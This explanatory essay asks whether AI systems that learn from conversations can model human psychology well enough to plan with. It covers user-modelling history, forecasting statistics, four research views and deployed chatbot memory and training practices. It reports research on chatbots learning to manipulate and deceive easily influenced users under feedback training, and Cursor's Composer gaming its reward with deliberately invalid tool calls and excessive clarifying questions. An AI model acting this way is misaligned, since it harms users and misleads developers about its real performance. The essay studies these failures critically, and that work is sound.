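# Can an AI That Learns From Its Conversations Build a Usable Model of Human Psychology?

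## What the claim says and how it can be tested

User modelling is the branch of computer science that studies how a system can represent the person using it and what the system can do with that representation. A user model can be as simple as a saved note that someone prefers short answers. It can also be a table of probabilities about the person's goals, or a pattern of activity inside a neural network that no engineer deliberately put there. Each of these is a user model because the system uses it to predict or respond to the person.

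People write to chatbots about work, illness, money and quarrels, at length and in their own words, which has produced a great deal of new material on human psychology. This has led to the strong claim that an AI system learning from its conversations will, over time, build probabilistic models of how people think and act that are accurate enough to plan with. Planning here means choosing an action by predicting how people would respond to each option and comparing the results.

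The claim can be about people in general or about one person. In *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979), the computer scientist Elaine Rich distinguished models of a "canonical" user, which a designer can build into a system once, from models of individuals, which the system has to construct as it goes. In current terms, a population model predicts how people in general, or some group of them, will behave, and an individual model predicts how one particular person will differ from the average. Skill at one does not carry over to the other. An AI may be quite certain that most people put off their tax returns, but this is little help in guessing whether a given user will. In *Users are individuals* (1983), Rich argued that users often vary so much that a model of the typical one is not enough.

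### Five steps

The claim is a chain, and any link can fail while the earlier ones hold.

1. The system retains something from its conversations.
2. What it retains reveals something about the psychology of the people in them, beyond the task they wanted done.
3. A model built on that material predicts behaviour.
4. The predictions improve as more conversations come in.
5. The predictions improve the system's choice of actions.

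An AI can retain what it learns from a conversation in two places. One is its weights, the numbers (often many billions) inside a language model that its behaviour depends on. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model, so a conversation changes them only if somebody runs further training on it. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) groups several methods as weight-based because they all adjust one shared set of numbers to reduce some measure of error. These include fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples; reinforcement learning from human feedback; and many forms of continual learning, which updates the weights during deployment using what the model encounters. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring outputs more likely, and the score can be a user's approval.

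Memory does not change the weights. The system saves text or a summary about a user and gives it to the model in later conversations, as chatbot memory products do. Training on conversations mostly improves a population model, because everyone who uses a system normally shares its weights. A saved note belongs to one account and can only help with that person.

The usual measure of what conversations reveal about a person is the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each is a scale on which everyone has a position. Psychology also includes beliefs, goals and temporary states, some of which may leave no trace in the text, however much of it there is. Knowing someone's traits also isn't enough to predict what they will do. A system could correctly rate a user as high in neuroticism and still be unable to predict whether she will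 accept a job offer.

Researchers usually report success at the second and third steps as a correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. At 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at 1 each can be predicted exactly from the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that can be accounted for by a straight-line prediction from the other, so 0.4 corresponds to 16% and 0.7 to 49%. Even a small correlation can reflect a real pattern. *Dyadic Person Similarity Predicts Similarity in Face Judgements*, a study of 307 people, found that people with more similar personalities judged faces more similarly, with a correlation of 0.194. That is clearly more than chance would explain, but too weak to predict reliably how similarly any one pair of people will judge faces.

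In the last step, "improve" means to make actions better relative to whatever goal the developer has set. If the goal is to sell subscriptions, a model that increases sales has improved the system's choices, even if the buyers regret their purchases.

### Three tests of "usable"

"Accurate enough to plan with" is too vague to test, so the claim needs specific criteria. A usable model must predict more accurately than the population average, estimate its uncertainty correctly, and lead to better choices of action.

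The comparison with the average comes from clinical psychology. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, asked whether psychological tests led to more correct decisions than a clinician could make from base rates alone. A base rate is the share of people who have the condition. Usually nobody could tell, because, as Meehl and Rosen complained, published studies almost never gave the base rates. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's users are highly anxious. A system that labels every user "not highly anxious" is right 70% of the time without having learned anything about any of them. A classifier that correctly identifies 70% of the anxious users and 70% of the others is also right 70% of the time. A model of an individual therefore has to predict better than a forecast of what the average person would do, which is already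 good on many questions.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the things it gives a 70% chance do happen. But a model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one user from another, as it would be in the example above if it gave every user a 30% chance of being highly anxious. Calibration therefore needs to be reported alongside the comparison with the average. The Brier score, a common measure, reflects both calibration and the ability to tell users apart. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

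Even a calibrated model that beats the average may not help a planner choose better actions. Suppose a chatbot can offer a reassuring check-in that gives a highly anxious user one unit of benefit but gives anyone else three units of annoyance. If *p* is the probability that the user is highly anxious, the offer does more good than harm on average only when *p* > 3 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 75%. A model that raises its estimate for a user from 30% to 59% has learned something true, but the chatbot still shouldn't offer the check-in.

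### The noise ceiling

People do not always give the same answer to the same question. Someone who rates a statement 4 may rate it 3 two weeks later for no reason worth modelling. The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach given this inconsistency.

The highest correlation one can expect to observe between two measures depends on the reliability of each, a number from 0 to 1 for how consistently a measure gives the same result. A researcher can estimate reliability by giving the same test twice and correlating the two sets of scores, or by splitting one test into halves, correlating those, and correcting upwards because each half is shorter than the whole. *Lexical selection in the semantically blocked cyclic naming task*, a study of how people retrieve words, gives this maximum correlation as the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

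highest observable correlation = √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

*Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?* reviews studies that compared attractiveness ratings of still and moving images. The observed correlation across the studies was 0.70. If both sets of ratings have a reliability of 0.73, they would correlate at only √(0.73 × 0.73) = 0.73 even if they measured exactly the same thing. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling gives a corrected correlation of 0.96. When the review used a different published reliability, about 0.84, the corrected correlation dropped to 0.83. A claim that a model has "almost reached the ceiling" therefore depends on how accurately the ceiling was estimated.

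The same arithmetic applies when one of the two measures is a machine's prediction. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) tested networks that predict how authentic people will find an image, and estimated the predictions' reliability from the agreement between separately trained copies of the same network. A model that always gave the same output for the same input would have a reliability of 1, and its correlation with a human measure whose reliability is 0.73 could reach √0.73, or about 0.85. The study averaged its human ratings over many people. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so the ceiling is higher for predicting a crowd's average answer than for predicting one member's. Raw scores for population models and individual models are therefore not directly comparable.

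Researchers can also use the ceiling to spot results that are too good. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noted that prominent brain-imaging papers reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality scores, higher than the reliability of either measure should have allowed.

### Ten cues that count as three

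The fourth step, that predictions improve with more data, seems the most likely of the five to be true. A user who talks to a chatbot every day for a year produces perhaps enough text to fill a shelf. How much that text improves predictions depends on an easily missed point about probability.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, explains how to use it to infer a hidden state such as depression from a test score and a base rate. The calculation is simplest in odds. With the earlier base rate, the probability that a new user is highly anxious is 0.3, so the odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. If 45% of highly anxious users repeatedly ask whether they have understood correctly, and 30% of other users do, the likelihood ratio of that cue is 45/30, or 1.5. Seeing the cue once multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 0.64,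 which raises the probability from 30% to 39%.

Ten cues of the same strength multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, which raises them by a factor of about 58. The odds become 24.7 to 1, and the probability about 96%.

That multiplication is valid only if the cues are independent, meaning that among equally anxious users, those who show one cue are no more likely to show another. Cues in conversations are rarely independent. A user who asks for reassurance, apologises for asking, checks the answer twice and writes "worried" three times may have an exam the next morning, which would explain all of these cues. Suppose the ten cues overlap so much that they provide only as much evidence as three independent ones. The factor is then 1.5³, or about 3.4, the odds are 1.45, and the probability is about 59%.

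A system that missed the overlap would fail all three tests. About 59% of users with this pattern of cues are highly anxious. Forecasting 96% for each of them gives a Brier score of about 0.38, whereas forecasting 59% gives 0.24. Ignoring the conversations and forecasting the base rate of 30% gives 0.33, which is also better than the overconfident system's score. The system would also choose the wrong action, because a check-in is worthwhile only above 75% and the actual rate is 59%.

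A little overlap is enough to do this. By a standard approximation, *n* cues with an average correlation of *c* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent ones. A correlation of 0.26 reduces ten cues to the equivalent of three. At that level even a thousand cues are equivalent to fewer than four, which leaves the probability at about 67%. More text of the same kind therefore adds little evidence. Text from the same user on a different kind of day, or a different kind of cue, would change the estimate more.

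### Grundy and Lumière

Rich's 1979 system, Grundy, recommended books. New users typed a few words to describe themselves, and each word could activate stereotypes, clusters of characteristics that tend to go together. The stereotype for a sports person included a strong taste for thrills and a dislike of romance, each with a confidence rating between 0 and 1,000. A stereotype for "any person" filled the gaps with middling values at very low ratings, so that anything more specific would override them. When a user turned down a book, Grundy asked about its reasons for the suggestion, starting with the least certain, and corrected the profile. It saved the profile for the user's next visit and also adjusted the stereotypes. After about twenty users, its stereotype of men had shifted away from fast, suspenseful novels, because the men who had used it were mostly intellectuals. Grundy was learning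 about each user and about the population from the same conversations.

Rich watched 23 people use Grundy. They thought 102 of 141 suggestions (72%) sounded good when Grundy drew on its user models, against 54 of 114 (47%) when it picked books at random. This is decent evidence that the user models did something, but it is weaker than it looks. In the random condition, Grundy also chose at random which features of a book to mention, so part of the gain may have come from more persuasive descriptions. More importantly, random selection is easy to beat. Rich did not compare Grundy with a system that offered everyone the most popular novels, which would have tested whether it could beat the population average. Rich was open about Grundy's misses. Grundy inferred that ten users cared about the conflict between art and science, and nine did. The tenth had no such interest, despite fitting three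 separate stereotypes that all predicted it.

Microsoft's Lumière project, which began in 1993, used explicit probabilities where Grundy had used rough confidence ratings. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for Excel that tracked menus, clicks and pauses to keep a running probability for each of about 40 problems the user might be having. Older actions counted for less, and in some versions their weight halved after a set number of later actions. If the user typed a question, its words also changed the probabilities, by a method described separately in *Inferring Informational Goals from Free-Text Queries* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1998). The prototype also did a simple form of planning, deciding when help was worth interrupting the user. It computed the probability that the user wanted help at all, and opened a small window when this passed a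 threshold the user could set.

Before building the system, the team had human experts watch a user's screen from another room and type advice. The experts could often work out what the user was trying to do, but they were typically unsure, and bad advice hindered users, who took it seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts took this as confirmation that they had guessed the goal correctly and sent more advice in the same direction. Any system that learns from conversations it also steers can similarly mistake the effects of its own advice for evidence that it understood the user.

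This research led to the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office '97, which had a much broader scope than the prototype, with up to thousands of possible goals in each application. But according to Horvitz and colleagues, it kept no lasting profile of the user, did not reason about the user's competence, considered only the most recent actions, and showed what it had inferred only when the user asked for help.

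## Four views of the claim

Rich chose what Grundy would record about its users, and the Lumière team listed the problems an Excel user might be having. Nobody writes such a list for a language model, which learns to predict the next word of a text and picks up whatever it represents about people in the process. Researchers disagree about how much models represent about people and how much that matters for influencing anyone. Their positions fall into four broad views, although few of these researchers set out to defend or attack the five-step claim as a whole.

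### The representation view

On this view, a system that predicts people well has to represent some of what makes them act as they do. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the clearest argument for it. People's beliefs and desires lead them to form an intention to communicate something, and that intention shapes the words they write. A language model has only the words, but the same beliefs usually shape a whole document, so a model that can infer them will predict the rest of it better. For example, to plausibly continue a text that begins with evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model has to infer something about what else a person who thinks this is likely to believe.

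Andreas demonstrated the effect with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed a set of propositions A, some a different set B, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author and consisted of propositions that author believed. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the articles without author labels.

Bayes' rule shows what the network could gain by working out what an article's author believes. Suppose the two sets are the same size and do not overlap. Half of all the propositions in the encyclopedia then come from A, so a model that ignores authorship will always give a 50% chance that the next proposition comes from A. But if an article's first three propositions all come from A, its author cannot believe only B, and an author who believes both sets would start that way only one time in eight. The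 odds are therefore 8 to 1 that the author believes only A, and the chance that the fourth proposition also comes from A is about 94%.

The network learned to make this inference. A simple classifier that read the network's internal activity at the fifth token (unit of text) of an article identified the type of author 98% of the time. If each token was one proposition and the sets did not overlap, this was close to the best possible accuracy, because one in sixteen of the authors who believe everything will start with five propositions from the same set. The activity also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for authors who believed A, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

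He found similar patterns in published work on real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings, and a single unit inside it learned to track whether a review was positive. Forcing that unit's value up or down changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

Andreas concludes only that language models "sometimes" infer "approximate, partial" representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and he describes the evidence as narrow slices that are useful for specific tasks. He also points out that many applications need a model of a specific agent, whereas training on text produces a model of a population. In 2022, models could read only a few thousand tokens at once, too few to hold a person's full set of beliefs and goals, and they had no built-in way to form long-term memories.

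In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) take a related approach, using people's choices instead of prose. Centaur is a language model that they trained further on people's decisions in 160 psychology experiments. Most theories in psychology cover one kind of behaviour. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people make choices but not how they learn, plan or explore. The same mind does all of these things, so Binz and colleagues want one model that predicts all of them. They expect more data to help, and would like to add each participant's age, personality and social background so that the model can capture individual differences. They propose to turn Centaur into a theory of the mind next, but do not claim that it is one already.

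Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, holds a version of this view as a warning. He expects AI systems to become better than people at emotional manipulation. In remarks quoted in TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*, he says they learned these skills by predicting the next word in documents from the web, because people manipulate each other a lot and the documents show how. This is a claim about a population model, and it would hold even if no system learned from its users. Hinton also makes a claim about individuals. Citing earlier studies, he says that if an AI and a human can both see someone's Facebook page, the AI is better at manipulating that person. The journalist adds that AI gets more data to refine its approach the more people interact with it, but this isn't among Hinton's quoted remarks.

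Liesl Yearsley bases her warning on her time as chief executive of Cognea, from 2007 to 2014, a company whose platform let developers build virtual bankers, companions and fitness coaches. In an essay for MIT Technology Review, *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, she recalls that people talked to these agents for longer than to human support staff doing the same job, and volunteered their passwords and details of their love lives. "Every behavioral change we at Cognea wanted, we got," she writes, and she says the company could double a product's sales. Yearsley had watched tens of millions of interactions, so her testimony deserves some weight, but the essay describes no comparison group. Her explanation also differs from the five-step claim. She attributes the influence to the relationships people formed with the agents, which personalisation helped to make possible,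 and does not mention any probabilistic model of the user.

### The shortcut view

A model can also predict well for the wrong reasons. In an email to Live Science for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Nai Ding compared this to a student who over-prepares for an exam and learns tricks for guessing the answers without understanding the material. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) gives examples of such tricks. In multiple-choice reading tests, "all of the above" is often correct, so a model can learn to favour it without reading the passage. In a record of someone's choices, a habit of repeating or alternating can give away the next choice whatever the task was. One check is to delete the task instructions. If the model still predicts much better than chance, it must be using other cues. Liu and Ding report signs of this in Centaur, but add that it does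 not make the general approach invalid.

Shortcuts matter more to a planner than to a forecaster. Suppose a company offers discounts to customers who seem about to leave. A model trained on its records may learn, correctly, that customers with discounts often cancel. That is fine for forecasting. But a planner that used the model to choose actions would try to prevent cancellations by ending the discounts, and would probably cause more. The pattern is reliable only while the company keeps offering discounts as it did in the data.

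Bowers and colleagues object more generally to judging models by their predictions. They argue that focusing on the successful predictions of neural network models of human vision, while playing down the failures, is unlikely to improve our understanding of how people see. *Centaur: A model without a theory* raises a similar concern about psychology as a whole. It argues that Centaur has not been severely tested and lacks even the most basic constraints on human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment can make it behave in wildly implausible ways. For instance, human memory is limited, and a system without those limits might match people's answers on easy tasks but differ completely on hard ones.

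The other half of this view concerns individuals. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, study digital twins, which are language models that receive one person's data and answer new questions as that person would. In their Bayesian description, the model's usual answer is the prior, and the data should move it towards that person's answer. They argue that the data move it in the right direction but not far enough, and that much of the movement reflects demographics such as age and politics rather than anything particular to the individual. Grundy's stereotypes were designed to work in a similar way.

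Some of this pull towards the average is correct. If a person's data are only weakly related to the question, the best estimate of their answer is close to everyone else's. A good forecaster's predictions therefore vary less than people's actual answers, so low variation alone does not show that a system failed to use the information it had. Peng and colleagues also grant that individual data help a model tell people apart, but they dispute that the data help enough to justify calling the model a twin.

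### The information view

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, doubt that influence depends much on knowing the person. In their trials on UK political issues, chatbots tended to change people's minds more when they made more checkable claims. Tailoring the conversation to the user had a small positive effect. They conclude that an AI's main advantage as a persuader is that it can produce a lot of relevant information almost instantly. That information does not have to be true, and the most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate.

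An example shows how tailoring could add so little. Suppose a chatbot has two arguments for a policy, one about cost and one about safety. For half of its users, the cost argument shifts opinion by 10 points and the safety argument by 6. For the other half, cost shifts opinion by 8 points and safety by 9. Using the cost argument on everyone shifts opinion by 9 points on average. With a perfect user model, the chatbot could pick the better argument for each person and raise the average to 9.5. It could gain more by finding a cost argument that is one point stronger for everyone, which would raise the average to 10. Users in this example differ quite a lot in how they respond to each argument, but knowing this helps only when it changes which argument the chatbot should use.

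This view is about persuasion, mostly on public questions. A maths tutor choosing the next exercise still needs to know what the student already understands, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't argue otherwise. Their argument also doesn't count against population models. One of their methods trained a model on past conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, then used its predictions to pick the best of a dozen or more candidate replies. This is planning in the sense of the claim, and it made some of the chatbots more persuasive.

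### The feedback view

The three views above are about what a system knows and what it can do with that knowledge. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, start instead from what its developers reward. If developers repeatedly train a chatbot by reinforcement learning on users' thumbs-up ratings, the training can't distinguish a reply that earned approval by helping from one that earned it by flattering or misleading the user. Training a system to maximise a reward therefore gives it an incentive to influence the source of the reward, which in this case is a person.

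Williams and colleagues give several reasons why users may approve of replies that don't benefit them. People like to have their opinions confirmed, and they often rate a reply before its harmful effects appear. They also cannot see everything the chatbot does, so a user may approve of a message saying a flight is booked when the booking failed. Some users may also deliberately reward harmful behaviour.

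None of this requires anyone to build a psychological model. A slot machine can keep people playing without storing anything about them, because its makers kept the designs that worked. But a chatbot, unlike a slot machine, can respond to differences between users. In Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, chatbots learned to behave differently towards users whose messages suggested that they were easily influenced. Such a cue already counts as a user model under the broad definition, although it may contain only an estimate of which users will reward which behaviour. Yearsley's essay also supports this view. She thinks that pressure to increase traffic and consumption may push the big technology companies towards AI that manipulates people, though she does not accuse them of bad intentions.

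### Where the views conflict

Much of the argument between the representation view and the shortcut view is about what a model is for. In The New York Times (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan said that his field's goal is understanding, not prediction, and Binz agreed that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind. A company that wants to plan with a model may not care about understanding. But it does need predictions that stay accurate when the system does something new, and the two views disagree about whether a model can provide them. Each view could also be right about a different kind of model, if language models represent people in general quite well but stay too close to the average when modeling an individual.

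The information view is compatible with either of them. An AI could predict a user's opinions accurately even if the argument that works best on her is the one that works best on everyone else. The conflict with Hinton's warning is only about whether seeing someone's Facebook page makes a large or a small difference.

The feedback view is also compatible with the shortcut view. A system might have a poor model of people and still find a tactic that works on them. Limiting what it stores about its users would then not remove the danger. A small average benefit from tailoring also does not rule out the targeting that Williams and colleagues describe. If a tactic shifts one user in fifty by 20 points and has no effect on the others, the average shift is only 0.4 points.

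The table shows what each view predicts at each of the five steps. Some entries extend a view's argument to a step that its holders do not discuss.

| Step | Representation view | Shortcut view | Information view | Feedback view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The system retains something from its conversations | Yes, if developers train on them, since conversations are more human text | Yes, but mostly patterns that many users share | No prediction | Yes, wherever developers train on users' reactions, even without memory |
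| 2. What it retains reveals psychology | Yes, including some beliefs, desires and intentions | Mostly demographics and surface habits | No prediction | It reveals at least which users reward which replies |
| 3. The model predicts behaviour | Well, including in new situations | Well in familiar situations, poorly in changed ones and for individuals | Possibly well, but persuasion does not depend on it | It predicts approval, and perhaps little else |
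| 4. Predictions improve with more conversations | Yes, for people in general and, given the right data, for individuals | Only for familiar situations, while predictions for individuals stay too close to the average | Perhaps, but more data about one user adds little persuasive power | Predictions of approval improve with each round of training |
| 5. Predictions improve the choice of actions | Yes, and knowing the individual adds a lot | Only while the situation resembles the training data | A population model helps to choose arguments, and an individual model adds little | Yes, if approval is the goal, sometimes at the user's expense |

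## Whether deployed systems learn from their conversations

Not every conversation with the big chatbots changes the system, although the first step of the claim, taken literally, implies that it does. If someone spends an evening telling ChatGPT about her divorce, the weights behind its answers will normally be the same the next morning. Its saved notes about her may have changed, though, and months later her conversation may become a tiny part of the training data for a new model.

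A conversation can affect a system through four channels.

| Channel | What the system keeps | Who it is about | How soon it has an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training on chats | Changes to the shared weights | Users in general | Usually months, with the next model |
| Memory | Text about one account | One user | In later conversations, often the next one |
| Frequent retraining on live use | Changes to the shared weights | Everyone who uses the product | Hours |
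| Weight updates during use | Changes to the weights, or to a small add-on | One user or many | After a message, or overnight |

The first three are in commercial use. The evidence for the fourth comes from research papers.

### Pooled training on chats

ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains that the setting allowing this is on by default for personal accounts, free or paid. Switching it off excludes only new conversations from training. By default, OpenAI does not train on what its business customers type.

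Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used to train on consumer chats only if users opted in. In 2025 it began training on them unless users opt out, as Wheeler reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as a choice, because new users set their preference at sign-up and existing users had to decide by 8 October 2025. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they don't. Commercial customers are exempt from the change.

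In Google's chatbot, Gemini, the setting is called Keep Activity. While it is on, Google saves a user's chats for 18 months by default and may train its models on them, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Human reviewers read some of the chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years even if the user deletes her activity.

All three companies may train on feedback from users who have opted out. If one of these users clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Google may use the feedback along with up to 24 hours of the user's recent chats. Anthropic's policy has allowed training on such feedback, and on chats flagged for safety review, since January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such policies. Users who have opted out therefore contribute training data mostly when they rate a reply, and proponents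 of the feedback view worry about training on such ratings.

These policies let the companies train on chats but explain little about how they do it, and the method affects what a model learns about people. A company could train a model to predict the user's own messages, which would teach it how people who write to chatbots think and talk. Or it could train the model only on the replies, with the user's messages as context, which would mainly teach it what a good reply looks like. Google describes something like the second. Its reviewers judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A model trained this way may still learn about people, but the reviewers' ideas of what users need shape what it learns.

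Either way, training on conversations builds a model of people in general. OpenAI reduces personal information in its training data, Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data, and Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before outside reviewers see them. The next model may be better at talking to people who are getting divorced, but it is not supposed to retain information about this particular woman.

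Pooled training is also slow. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, engineers at the code-editor company Cursor, write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid workers' labels and release a new model only every few months.

### Memory for one user

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the three designs ChatGPT's memory has had since April 2024. The first saved notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It missed what users didn't tell it to save, and its notes went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that writes memories from a user's past chats without being asked. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026) reports that the third design, which bases the whole system on dreaming, began to reach users on 4 June 2026.

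Dreaming also revises old memories. After a trip, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT should stop recommending restaurants there. ChatGPT looks for relevant details when they are likely to help, rather than going through everything it has for each reply.

In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks for help with their Singapore trip. ChatGPT plans it around wildlife photography and quiet dinners, and adds that Singapore's hotels generally have plenty of air conditioning but that this user's requirement is "unusually strict". That remark amounts to a very small model of one person. But OpenAI chose the example, so it may not be typical, and the user had probably told ChatGPT about the air conditioning requirement, so ChatGPT may not have inferred it.

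OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT's memory system lets it recall facts about the user, follow her preferences and keep up with the passage of time, and reports that the new design improved all three. In one test, a user who has said she is vegetarian asks for meal ideas, and ChatGPT passes if it suggests vegetarian ones. Remembering this is useful, but none of the three tests measures whether memory helps ChatGPT predict something the user has not told it, such as whether she will cook the meals.

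The claim is also about probabilistic models, but this kind of memory is ordinary text. OpenAI does not describe ChatGPT as having anything like Grundy's confidence ratings. If a note records that someone hates crowded restaurants, the model that reads it has to estimate how likely she is to turn down a particular restaurant.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about her, but the summary is incomplete, as is the list of sources that sometimes appears below a reply. ChatGPT can also draw on saved files and connected apps such as Gmail, so if its picture of a user improves over a year, some of the improvement may come from her email rather than her conversations. The help page also states that when a user allows training, OpenAI may use what ChatGPT remembers about her, along with her chats, to improve its models.

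Google offers much the same for Gemini. Users can ask it to save facts, such as that they don't own a car, as described in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. By default, Gemini also uses past chats to make its replies more relevant, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. The data Google says it collects includes "chat summaries and personalized insights" that Gemini generates, and users' Search or YouTube history if they connect those services. Both companies offer temporary chats that add nothing to memory.

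### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor retrains models on data from live use every few hours. It started with a feature called Tab and later did the same for its coding agent, Composer. Tab predicts what a programmer will do next in a file and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a large record of which suggestions people accept.

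Jackson and colleagues explain the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the probability that the programmer will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when *p*, its chance of being accepted, is above 25%. The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. The engineers don't program an estimate of *p* into Tab, but they presume that training produces one inside the network, or at least a representation of whether *p* is above 25%.

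Of the deployed systems described here, Tab comes closest to the claim. It predicts what a person will do, uses the prediction to choose an action and learns from what the person then does. Each round of training takes 1.5 to 2 hours, including the time to release the new version and collect data on it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to dismiss. Tab got better at judging when not to make a suggestion, but it predicts only whether someone will press a key in the next few seconds.

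Composer carries out larger tasks, such as editing several files on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe its loop:

1. Cursor releases a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model's weights, and collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
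4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to catch anything that has become much worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the loop starts again.

One round takes about five hours. The speed matters because feedback is most informative about the model that received it. After an update, some of the earlier complaints are about mistakes the model no longer makes, and training on them for too long can strengthen a habit until it no longer helps. The rewards are also noisy, so each round needs a lot of data.

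Cursor compared versions of Composer by giving them to different users. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and replies came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, but they measured the effects on real users at work, which most research on learning from users does not do. The improvements are fairly small for a process that uses billions of tokens each round.

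Coding models normally train in simulated environments, and a simulated computer can be almost perfect. Jackson and colleagues write that the person using it is much harder to simulate, and that any model of the user adds errors of its own, so the team had a good reason to use real people. This counts against the strong version of the claim, because a company with a sufficiently accurate population model of programmers could train Composer on simulated programmers instead. Cursor has trillions of tokens of interactions and still prefers real users, though with so many available, it has less need to build good simulated ones.

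Composer also learned ways to score well without helping. It reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer wasn't penalized for failing a task if it made an invalid call. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

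In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and there was no penalty for code it had not written. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, but this reward never discouraged asking too much, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. A user might have thought this version had become more attentive to what she wanted, when it had actually learned to exploit a gap in the scoring.

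Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than with a benchmark, because people trying to get work done notice when it isn't getting done. That seems right for code, which either runs or doesn't, but it is less clear for a chatbot that gives marriage advice.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Each would learn from a smaller group of users but still would not model an individual.

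### What users write back

Most chatbot users never press a button to accept a reply, but many write back. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, used a language model to sort users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% were new requests. Another 27% were further attempts at the same request with some feedback, such as asking for more detail, and 5% simply repeated the request. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages were further attempts with feedback.

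Jin and colleagues used this material in two training methods. In the first, the model uses the user's follow-up to rewrite a reply she was unhappy with, and is then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. The second method also works for requests without a follow-up. A language model summarises the user's preferences from her past conversations in a short description, which the paper calls a persona. The model being trained then writes 64 replies to a request, a second model uses the persona to score them, and the first is trained to prefer the highest-scoring reply to the lowest-scoring one.

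Both methods beat the comparison methods at personalisation and following instructions, and human judges broadly agreed. Jin and colleagues also tried the first method on maths, with simulated users who pointed out where a solution went wrong without saying how to fix it. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

The requests and follow-ups in the main experiments came from real people talking to ChatGPT, not to the model being trained. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues replaced its replies with new ones from Meta's Llama. A complaint about ChatGPT's answer therefore became feedback on a different answer, which it might not fit. The paper shows that logs of other people's conversations can improve a model, but not that a model can improve through its own conversations.

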